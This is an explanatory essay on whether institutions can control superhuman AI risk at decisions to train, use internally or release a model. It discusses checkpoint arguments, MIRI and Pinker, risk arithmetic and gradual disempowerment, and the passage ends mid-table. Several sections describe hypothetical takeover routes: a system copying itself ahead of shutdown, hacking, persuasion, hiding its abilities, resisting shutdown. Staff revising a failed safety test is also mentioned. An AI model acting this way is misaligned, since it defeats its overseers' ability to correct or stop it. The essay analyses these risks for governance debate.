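# Deciding whether to train and deploy superhuman AI: can institutions control the risk at that point?

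## What are the decisions to train and deploy an AI system, and who makes them?

Developers of advanced AI choose how large a system to build, buy or rent the computers, train the system, test it, let their own staff use it and then, usually, sell access to outsiders. Somebody could stop the process at any of these steps. A *go/no-go decision* is a decision about whether to proceed with a training run, use inside the company or release to the public. These decisions bear on the dispute over whether human institutions could control an AI system much more capable than people and, if not, whether they could at least prevent anyone from building one.

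*Superhuman AI* is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls much the same thing "superintelligence". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper that adopts Bostrom's definition, points out that the definition covers planning and social skills, including persuasion and manipulation.

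An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines misalignment slightly differently, as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. It uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include even biases the model learned in training. For example, a system would be misaligned if it gave confident wrong answers that passed human checking when it had the information that they were wrong. In misuse, by contrast, a person directs the system to do the harm. One speaker quoted in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) objected to the vocabulary of alignment because people disagree about what they want, so there is no single set of human wishes for a system to match. That objection matters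 a good deal for how a chatbot should talk about politics, but probably less for a system that might escape human control.

In this debate, *institutions* are the organisations (company boards, regulators and courts) and rules (laws, treaties and professional standards) through which people make and enforce collective decisions.

### The sociotechnical approach

The *sociotechnical approach* puts institutions at the centre of AI safety by treating safety as a property of people, organisations, incentives and technology together, not of the model alone. Its best-known statement is *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), a one-page editorial in *Science*. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and AI companies were reportedly spending heavily on safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.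 Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

Valenzuela and Harding report that at a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Lazar described the sociotechnical approach to AI safety as combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power. The workshop brought together AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability and ethics in AI, two groups that had mostly worked separately. The ideas behind the approach are older than either group. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, trace them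 to science and technology studies, a field that emerged in the mid-20th century and whose scholars hold that no technology is a neutral tool. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that safety engineers have long worked this way.

The sociotechnical approach covers more than present-day harms. Curtis and colleagues include work on superintelligence in its scope. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk posted by the research organisation FAR.AI, starts from the risk of human extinction and argues that a company has too little reason to pay for enough safety, because safety is expensive and a common good. Shah and colleagues, writing from the technical side, concede something similar when they set aside what they call structural risks, which are harms that arise between many parties and that no single party could have prevented by changing its behaviour. They do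 so partly because addressing such risks often requires new norms or institutions.

### The objection and the reply

The *restraint objection* is the claim that human institutions cannot restrain a misaligned superhuman AI once it exists. Such a system could out-plan the people overseeing it, copy itself to other computers, and use persuasion or hacking to get past any safeguard a board or regulator imposed. If so, better institutions would not help against the most important danger.

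The *build-decision reply* is that institutions matter chiefly by deciding whether anyone builds, scales up or releases a superhuman AI system. At that point they are dealing with companies, budgets and employees, which they have some experience restraining. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* quotes, gave a short version of this reply, "don't build one," when he discussed an all-powerful doomsday computer in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

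### One model, from budget to download

A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The first decision in developing one is whether to fund it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A large share of that goes on computing power. The first stage of training, which needs the most computation, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent.

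The first stage is *pretraining*. Over weeks or months, an algorithm uses billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but little refinement. In *post-training*, developers refine it, for instance with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A rule based only on the size of the pretraining run would therefore miss part of these gains.

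Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, as well as ordinary faults. A model can do damage before its release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

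The next step is usually *internal deployment*, in which the company that made the model uses it before or without releasing it publicly. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, stress that a model at this stage is already doing real work. It often runs with fewer safeguards than the public version, and it may have permissions that no customer gets, such as reading the company's own code or launching new training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report written to start a discussion of how to govern internal deployment, expects the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them.

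Public release usually means that customers send requests over the internet to a model running on computers the company controls. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page. Some developers go further and publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. A November 2025 interim update in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) series of expert assessments put these open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

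| Stage | Who can say no | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scale, purchase of computing power | Executives, board, investors, chip makers, cloud suppliers | Mostly: it can cancel orders or put the chips to other work, at a cost |
| Pretraining | Executives, research leaders; the cloud supplier, if the company rents | Yes, if it holds the only copy: it can stop the run and delete the weights |
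| Post-training | Executives, research leaders | Yes, if it has kept an earlier version |
| Testing | Executives, on evidence from testers | Mostly, though any harm done during a test remains |
| Internal deployment | Executives, sometimes the board; a regulator or court, where the law covers internal use | In part: it can withdraw access, but the model's code and research remain in use |
| Public release | Executives, board; a regulator or court, where the law allows | In part: it can switch off access, but cannot recall the outputs |
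| Publication of weights | Executives, board; a regulator or court, but only beforehand | No |

Copying is mostly what makes a step permanent. A model's weights are a file, and a company that holds the only copy can delete it. The company loses that option if someone steals the file, and deliberately gives it up if it publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring. Releasing a model to the public without its weights also lets its abilities spread, but more slowly. Through *distillation*, other developers can train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the student some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. These student models keep running even if the developer switches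 off the original.

### Who holds the decision

The engineers and researchers who do the work can object, refuse or resign at every stage, but their refusal does not bind their colleagues. More senior people hold the formal authority. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is a *safety framework*, a company's published policy on which capabilities or risks require safeguards, delay or a halt. Under it, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The chief executive and this officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to check commercial pressure.

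According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, the board and the trust must both approve when the case for going ahead rests partly on *marginal risk*, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a review process before internal deployment. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously, and at least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions. These measures do not give ordinary employees a veto. The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

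Outsiders influence these decisions in other ways. Investors can refuse funding, and shareholders with enough votes can replace directors, but neither normally approves individual training runs. Cloud suppliers can refuse or cut off customers. A chip maker loses most of its leverage once it sells the chips, and that leverage may be weakening anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that methods for spreading training across many data centres have made many projects less dependent on large central installations.

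Regulators and courts can intervene in a step only if a law covers it and they know it is happening. Both conditions are uncertain for internal deployment. Kwon and Casper found that existing and proposed rules differ on whether internal use counts, and that such use produces none of the usual signals, such as user complaints or press coverage. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site. Outsiders therefore have the most influence at the beginning, when a company needs money and chips, and at release, when everyone can see the product, while the company makes the decisions in between largely on its own.

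### Where things stand in late 2026

No AI system is yet superhuman in the sense defined above. Mills reported on 24 November 2026 that even the internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field, though they were far more powerful than anything the two companies had released. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

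More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills about arguments over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic said that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work, and a spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Six days later, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company, three weeks after its last major release, had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

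## Why might the decision to build matter more than restraint afterwards?

One argument for focusing on the decision to build comes from people who thought the danger exaggerated. They argued that a hostile superintelligence could do nothing until humans had built it, powered it and given it something to control, and that humans could refuse at each step. The philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors collected remarks of this kind from the popular press and arranged them into premises and a conclusion, which they called the *Checkpoints for Intervention Argument*. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, they reject most of it, but they find the decision whether to build the system at all more promising than the other checkpoints.

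### The five checkpoints

Someone who makes this argument can accept that superintelligence is a coherent idea, that it might arrive one day and that its goals might conflict with human ones. The opening premise is that such a system could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints. The next premise lists five of them, without ruling out others:

1. People choose whether to build a superintelligent AI.
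2. People choose whether to give up control of the resources it needs to exist and function.
3. People choose whether to develop a fully automated economy.
4. People choose whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological weapons.
5. People choose whether to shut it down if it begins to pose a threat.

The last premise is that anyone who reaches a checkpoint has a chance to intervene. The conclusion is that humans can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well when they get those chances.

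The middle of the list draws heavily on a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Blake Richards and three co-authors. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, computer chips and data centres, and so would try to preserve them, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without humans only in a fully automated economy, which they considered a long way off, and people would have many chances to reconsider before then.

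There is a gap between the last premise and the conclusion. An opportunity to intervene helps little if the intervention would fail. But only one checkpoint has to work, so even fairly weak ones might together give good protection. If each of the four checkpoints after construction had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail only one time in sixteen. However, if the same abilities that got a system past one checkpoint also got it past the others, the four would give little more protection than one.

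### Why the later checkpoints look weak

Swoboda and colleagues raise roughly this objection. They think anyone relying on the four later checkpoints underestimates what a superintelligence could do with the abilities listed in the restraint objection. Persuasion and profits from financial trading would get it resources that nobody had agreed to give it. Hacking would get it into military networks even if nobody had granted it access to weapons. Copies placed on other networks beforehand would survive the off switch. The system could also become so embedded in power grids and banking that shutting it down would disrupt society, or it could threaten to retaliate.

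The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt superintelligence development, gives a reason to expect such behaviour. MIRI's introductory essay *The Problem*, written mainly by Rob Bensinger, compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a leading chess program. Stockfish captures pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates its opponent. Similarly, a system with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if it has no survival instinct. MIRI also expects such a system to hide its abilities until it could act decisively. The system could prepare several routes to power at once and would need only one to work.

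Nobody has tested any of this on a superintelligence, and the argument depends largely on how superintelligence is defined. A system that greatly exceeds people at planning and persuasion will, almost by definition, get past safeguards that depend on people out-planning it. It would still face physical limits. The computer scientist Ramez Naam, whom Steven Pinker quotes, observed that an AI with a design for a faster chip would still have to get the chip made, in a factory that needs enormous energy and materials from all over the world. MIRI similarly concedes that a civilisation that thought ten thousand times faster than ours would not develop technology ten thousand times faster. Relying on factories would slow the system down, but it would not give people a veto if the system could pay or deceive those who ran the factories.

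MIRI points out that as businesses and governments come to rely on AI, switching it off would do them more harm. An operator with a working off switch could therefore still be unwilling to use it. This holds even for systems well short of superhuman.

None of these difficulties arises before construction, because there is no opponent yet. But Swoboda and colleagues note that the early checkpoint assumes people can recognise that they are about to build a dangerous AI, and that humanity will cooperate to stop anyone from building it. They doubt both assumptions, and call this checkpoint "more promising" only in comparison with four others that they think would fail. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the problem of recognition in response to Pinker, since developers might create such a system without intending to.

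### How Eric Schmidt changed position

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known statement of confidence that people could switch off a dangerous AI. At a conference in Stockholm in 2016, he was asked about warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. He replied, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" (Business Insider, *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*). He then described people racing to switch off machines while the AI moved itself to others, and dismissed the scene as a movie. Swoboda and colleagues take that scenario seriously, but they expect the AI's copies to be in place before anyone starts switching machines off.

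By May 2023 Schmidt was calling the concern "existential", according to Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023). He used the word in a weaker sense than is usual in this debate, to mean very many people harmed or killed, not necessarily extinction. Swoboda and colleagues note that he worried mostly about malicious people using AI, not about a superintelligence with its own goals.

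In December 2024, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt said that people should seriously think about unplugging an AI system once it can improve itself, and should make sure that it cannot counteract the attempt (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). Asked whether such a system could do that, he answered that "in theory" somebody had better have a hand on the plug. Futurism's *The technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions* adds that Schmidt did not expect humans to be able to police AI and suggested that other AI systems might do it. This would shift the problem to the policing systems, which would have to be both capable and trustworthy.

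Schmidt has also predicted a very serious regulatory response when *recursive self-improvement* begins, with AI models building more capable models, which then do the same. *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement*, an online forum discussion of that prediction, contains the objections that regulators would be starting work when the process was already escaping their control, and that somebody would need physical access to every computer involved.

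In March 2025 Schmidt co-authored a plan for intervening much earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres, and expect the threat of sabotage to deter such projects. They consider one state's accidental loss of control a danger to all the others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of the plan, describes the intended result as a world in which no one builds superintelligent AI. Over nine years, Schmidt thus moved from the fifth checkpoint to something close to the first, although his plan relies on force, while Swoboda and colleagues had cooperation in mind.

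Others have since taken similar positions. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. In September, a group of AI pioneers and executives warned that the world was not ready for such an "intelligence explosion", according to *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026). If they are right, there is limited time to decide whether to build superhuman AI, because models would eventually do some of the building themselves.

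### The same advice from opposite camps

Steven Pinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares all say not to build superhuman AI, though they disagree about the danger. Pinker thinks it is mostly a fantasy, while Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, think it is close to certain.

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker gives his advice about the doomsday computer almost in passing, after explaining why he does not expect anyone to build one. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, not the source of the goal. In his view, humans want to dominate rivals because natural selection was a competition, while a designed system could as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that willingly cook themselves for people to eat. Even a power-hungry AI would be an "impotent brain in a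 vat" without human cooperation. He adds that engineers develop AI step by step and test it before they use it.

On this view, not building a doomsday computer requires no sacrifice, because nobody wants one. Pinker wrote in 2018 that he knew of no project to build a general AI. That part of the argument no longer holds. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out specifically to build one. Some of the world's most valuable companies would now have to give up what they were founded to make.

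Yudkowsky and Soares make that request. The central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The title omits a condition stated in the sentence Lawfare quotes from the book, which predicts that everyone will die if a group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. A much better science of AI could therefore change the prediction. MIRI, in the essay that Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, likewise asks for a halt until developers can align such a system, and suspects that this could take several generations of researchers. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive policy response soon.

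Both camps start from the premise that intelligence and goals are separate. This worries MIRI because, if intelligence does not bring good goals with it, developers have to instil them, and MIRI does not believe they know how. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well for reasons its developers never intended. MIRI compares this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to nourishing food and now leads people to junk food. The main crux between the camps is probably whether a system would seek power. Pinker infers from the shared premise that a designed system need not want power. MIRI replies that a system might seek power even if it does not want it for its own sake, because control and resources help with nearly any goal.

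Pinker and MIRI also disagree about testing. Pinker trusts engineers to find faults before they hand over control. MIRI objects that a test is informative only if it resembles the real situation. Giving someone power in a board game while they know they are being watched doesn't show whether they would abuse real power. If Pinker is right, the later checkpoints are stronger than Swoboda and colleagues allow, but if MIRI is right, developers would have to decide whether to build without the evidence they most need.

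Aguirre supports the same advice by arguing that many of the dangers would remain even if developers solved alignment: a few companies could absorb much of the economy, and a state that feared a rival's superintelligence might go to war to stop it. He wants governments to forbid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and to encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

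### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when the decision to build matters more than restraint and when it does not. Treat the risk as a product of three chances:

risk = chance that someone builds the system × chance that it is misaligned × chance that restraint fails

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody builds a superhuman system, a 20% chance that it is misaligned, and a 95% chance that institutions fail to restrain it if it is. The risk of an unrestrained, misaligned system is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95, or 17.1%. For comparison, take a weaker system that institutions could restrain 80% of the time.

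| Case | Someone builds it | It is misaligned | Restraint fails | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman system | 90% | 20% | 95% | 17.1% |
| Restraint works twice as often | 90% | 20% | 90% | 16.2% |
| Chance of building halved | 45% | 20% | 95% | 8.6% |
| Weaker system | 90% | 20% | 20% | 3.6% |
| Restraint works 90% of the time | 90% | 20% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Chance of building halved | 45% | 20% | 20% | 1.8% |

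For the superhuman system, doubling the success rate of restraint from 5% to 10% lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, while halving the chance of building halves the risk. To halve the risk through restraint alone, institutions would have to raise its success rate to 52.5%. For the weaker system, raising the success rate of restraint from 80% to 90% also halves the risk, and is probably much easier than halving the chance of building.

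This comparison makes the build-decision reply look a little stronger than it is, because it sets a large change in one number against a small change in another. Point for point, the two are nearly equal in the superhuman case. Taking one percentage point off the chance of building lowers the risk by 0.19 points, and adding one point to the success of restraint lowers it by 0.18. If institutions could bring the chance of building down only from 90% to 85%, the risk would be about 16.2%, no better than if they doubled the success of restraint. The reply therefore holds only if restraint of a superhuman system will stay close to hopeless whatever institutions do, and if they can greatly reduce the chance of building. In the weaker case, adding a point to the success of restraint lowers the risk four and a half times as much as taking a point off the chance of building.

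The middle number, the chance of misalignment, matters as much as the others, and people disagree about it most. If it is 1%, nearer to Pinker's view, the risk from the superhuman system is 0.9%, and halving the chance of building cuts that by less than half a percentage point. If it is 95%, nearer to MIRI's, the risk is 81%, and halving the chance of building cuts it by about 41 points. Halving the chance of misalignment from 20% to 10% would reduce the risk as much as halving the chance of building. The arithmetic is therefore no reason to put the build decision ahead of alignment research. MIRI puts it first because it doubts that the research will succeed in time. A delay could help with both, if researchers used the time well.

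The formula also omits the benefits of building the system. In the superhuman case, there is a 72% chance that somebody builds the system and it is aligned, and halving the chance of building cuts that to 36%. Someone who expects an aligned superintelligence to cure most diseases could accept every number in the table and still object to halving the chance of building it. Aguirre argues that tools could deliver most of the benefits.

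Finally, the first number is the chance that *anyone* builds the system, which no single company controls. Suppose three developers each have an independent 54% chance of building it. The chance that at least one does is then about 90%. If one gives up for good, it falls only to 79%, and if two give up it is still 54%. The risk also depends on which two give up. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being misaligned if either of two careful developers builds it and a 40% chance if the third does, which averages out at the original 20%. If only the first system built matters and the careful two stop, the risk rises from about 17% to 20.5%. MIRI likewise argues that a cautious project that halts does nothing to stop an incautious one, and therefore asks for a worldwide ban.

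## Is there one decisive moment, or does the risk build up through many small choices?

The build-decision reply assumes that the danger comes from a particular system that somebody could refuse to build. Some writers think this overstates the importance of development, because AI does most of its good or harm when people use it. Others describe how people could lose control of their economies and governments through a long series of purchases that each seem sensible, without anyone ever approving a dangerous system.

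### Harm that comes with adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, emphasise adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because better models change little until companies turn them into products and organisations rearrange their work around them. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, and factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories.

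They also expect safety concerns to slow adoption wherever mistakes are costly. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Epic's more complex tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

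Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely. But they deny that it will greatly outperform people who use AI, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They care more about *power*, the ability to change one's surroundings. They think a capable system becomes dangerous only if it gains power, and that organisations can prevent this with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They therefore reject the premise that the restraint objection relies on and the build-decision reply accepts. They intend their argument to hold however fast the models improve.

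The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restricting access to powerful models relies on a single point of control and gains a few months at most, because rivals soon match the leaders. If that is right, the decision to build loses most of its importance. The essay recommends working on *resilience* instead, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could improve the screening of synthetic biology orders and help hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. A developer that held back a model would still give defenders some time to prepare.

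The estimate of a few months measures how quickly followers match a model that a leader has already built. Followers can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, so they might take much longer if no leader had built the model. The estimate is therefore a stronger argument against holding back a finished model than against declining to train one.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against a system that acts on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the 2026 essay that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same would be true of a misaligned system that had copied itself to other computers. Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on much the same defences in both cases, so the argument again depends on whether those defences could hold against a system far more capable than the defenders.

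An AI company also doesn't have to wait for customers or courts before it uses a model in its own research. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers that AI was changing their field first. He defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration.

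Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI as already speeding up AI development, but says full recursive self-improvement is neither here yet nor inevitable. That is some way short of a discontinuity. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that even if models improved quickly, automating the economy would still involve court cases, compliance work and old computer systems. These obstacles are a good reason to expect slow effects on the economy, but they do not slow AI development inside the laboratory.

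*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments are about how fast and how far AI will develop, not its direction. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right only about speed, the decision whether to build a superhuman system comes later, with more warning. For that decision never to arise, they must also be right that AI cannot greatly outperform people who use AI.

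### A struggle without a finishing line

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), Stephen Casper accepts that AI as good as people at most tasks could threaten humanity's survival. He does not forecast when it will arrive, and he argues that no single moment will decide the outcome. He reasons that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will control the technology everywhere or the technology will spread. He expects it to spread, as powerful technologies have in the past. For example, nuclear weapons could have allowed one country to dominate the world in the 1940s, but no country did.

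Casper expects that once many developers have superhuman AI, some will be reckless or malicious. He compares this to nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want, yet the danger of nuclear war persists because of institutions. He would therefore focus on building government capacity, making developers more transparent and preparing for disasters.

The reply about the decision to build concerns a system that humanity might not survive, but Casper's argument assumes that humanity does survive. He can set that danger aside more easily than MIRI can because, as he told a critic, he thinks existing alignment techniques are more likely than not already good enough.

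One reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, replied that the struggle would last a few decades at most, and that systems much smarter than people would then find today's coordination problems easy to solve. Casper doubted that AI would become so powerful and so deeply embedded in the world that normal human institutions would have to give way to a small regime. The reader answered that no such regime was necessary, since smarter participants could coordinate better.

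Even within a few decades, institutions could face many decisions about whether to build superhuman AI. Suppose they face 20 and get each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they get all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% reliability, it is about 82%. If a single mistake would be fatal, as MIRI expects, these odds favour a lasting ban over judging each system as it comes. Casper's emphasis on preparing for disasters makes more sense if institutions could recover from mistakes and learn from them. In either case, institutions could still control the risk when deciding whether to build, but they would have to keep working for decades.

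### Losing control without anyone agreeing to it

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a failure that involves no single superhuman system. Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. They let it take over more of their management, because automated companies negotiate and build faster than the rest. These companies come to trade mostly with one another. Eventually people realise that the companies are using up things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, but by then people depend on them too heavily to stop them. Replacing one company or one AI system would change little, because a competitor would take its place. Nobody in Critch's story decides to create a fully automated economy, whereas the Checkpoints argument treats it as something people choose.

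Critch argues that companies will deploy an AI system once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over competitors. This is his answer to the objection that a system that truly served its owners would not help to destroy them. A system could meet that standard of reliability and still be unsafe if every company had one. His scenario requires AI that can run a company and enough competition to make refusing to deploy it expensive, but no sudden jump in capability.

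In 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors described a slower process they called *gradual disempowerment*. Governments and economies serve people partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI could do most of this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Voting and regulation might not make up for the lost incentive, because those who gained from AI could use their wealth to influence both. The argument assumes that AI eventually replaces human labour and judgment across most of society, but it does not assume rapid progress or a system that seeks power.

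Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that handing authority to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. People may keep the right to overrule the systems, the option of replacing them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain that authority. They might not notice when they reach that point, because dependence can build up without any decisive incident.

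Refusing to build AI that could run companies or replace most workers would prevent both outcomes, so it is not strictly wrong to say that the risk can be controlled when deciding whether to build. But nobody would have an obvious reason to refuse, because each new system would be useful and might pass every test of whether it did what its owner wanted.

### Who could decide for thousands of users?

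Those who think institutions can control the risk when deciding whether to build superhuman AI can answer that many small choices to adopt AI still depend on a few larger decisions. Many companies rent AI from a few developers, who decide whether to release a model, what customers may do with it and when to withdraw it. Institutions could control those decisions, for example if governments set conditions on the developers.

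However, developers often cannot tell which uses are harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email, with no way to tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Similarly, when a customer orders software to help run a company, nothing in the order shows whether the economy as a whole is becoming too dependent on AI. With open-weight models, the developer may not even know who the users are.

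Users know more about what they are doing, but each has little reason to hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 companies can each gain $100,000 a year by automating their management, and that each one's automation does $300,000 of damage, spread evenly over all of them. Each company bears only $30 of the damage it causes, so it automates. Once they have all automated, each gains $100,000 and loses $300,000. A board that refused would still give up $100,000 to save its own company $30, and no board can decide for all the companies.

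A legislature could still make one rule for all 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation can end such races by making companies bear the costs of poor safety, and they cite meatpacking, mining and aviation. In their comparison of four self-driving car companies, Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety outcomes, and fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Four companies is a small sample, but the Cruise case does show a regulator stopping a deployment that was already under way.

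Crashes are unusually easy to trace to a company, though. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators have been much slower to act on social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause. Gradual disempowerment would probably resemble the social media case, because nobody could trace a loss of human influence to one purchase. To prevent it, a government would have to measure dependence on AI across the economy and set a limit before the harm was obvious. That is possible in principle but much harder than refusing permission for one training run.

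### How organisations drift past a decision

A formal decision point does not guarantee that anyone really decides. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters in spaceflight, nuclear power, banking and other fields. Their evidence is about how organisations handle warnings, so it is relevant to any company deciding whether to go ahead. They reject the idea of existential risk from hypothetical future AI, however, and would probably object to seeing their work in a debate about superhuman systems.

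The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for. But NASA and its contractor had come to accept flaws that had not yet caused a disaster, a habit the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the *normalization of deviance*, and pressure at both organisations kept the warnings from stopping the launch. NASA made a formal go/no-go decision, but years of small compromises had made it very difficult to decide against launching.

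At Silicon Valley Bank, there was barely a decision to accept the risk. A test by the bank's risk department showed that a rise in interest rates could hurt the bank badly. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. An AI developer could drift into danger in the same way if a model failed a safety test and the staff revised the test. Each revision might be defensible, and no one would have to formally accept the danger.

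Responsibility also becomes unclear when many people work on a complex system, which Kroll and colleagues call the problem of many hands. They think that, besides letting employees object, the organisation must agree beforehand which warnings will stop the work, so that staff do not have to win the argument again each time.

Their example of such an agreement is the "error budget" that Google and other large technology companies use. Managers agree in advance how much failure a service may have, and delay new features if failures exceed that amount. They can override the limit, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards. An error budget is a kind of *gate*, a rule that forbids the next step until a stated condition is met. It works partly because a reputation for reliability is good for business in the long run. Where safety conflicts with a company's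 interests, Kroll and colleagues think outsiders, such as regulators, have to impose the commitment.

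## Which matters most: holding back training, internal use or public release?

A company can put a gate before training, before internal use or before public release. The earlier the gate, the more a refusal prevents.

| If a company refuses to | It prevents | It does not prevent |
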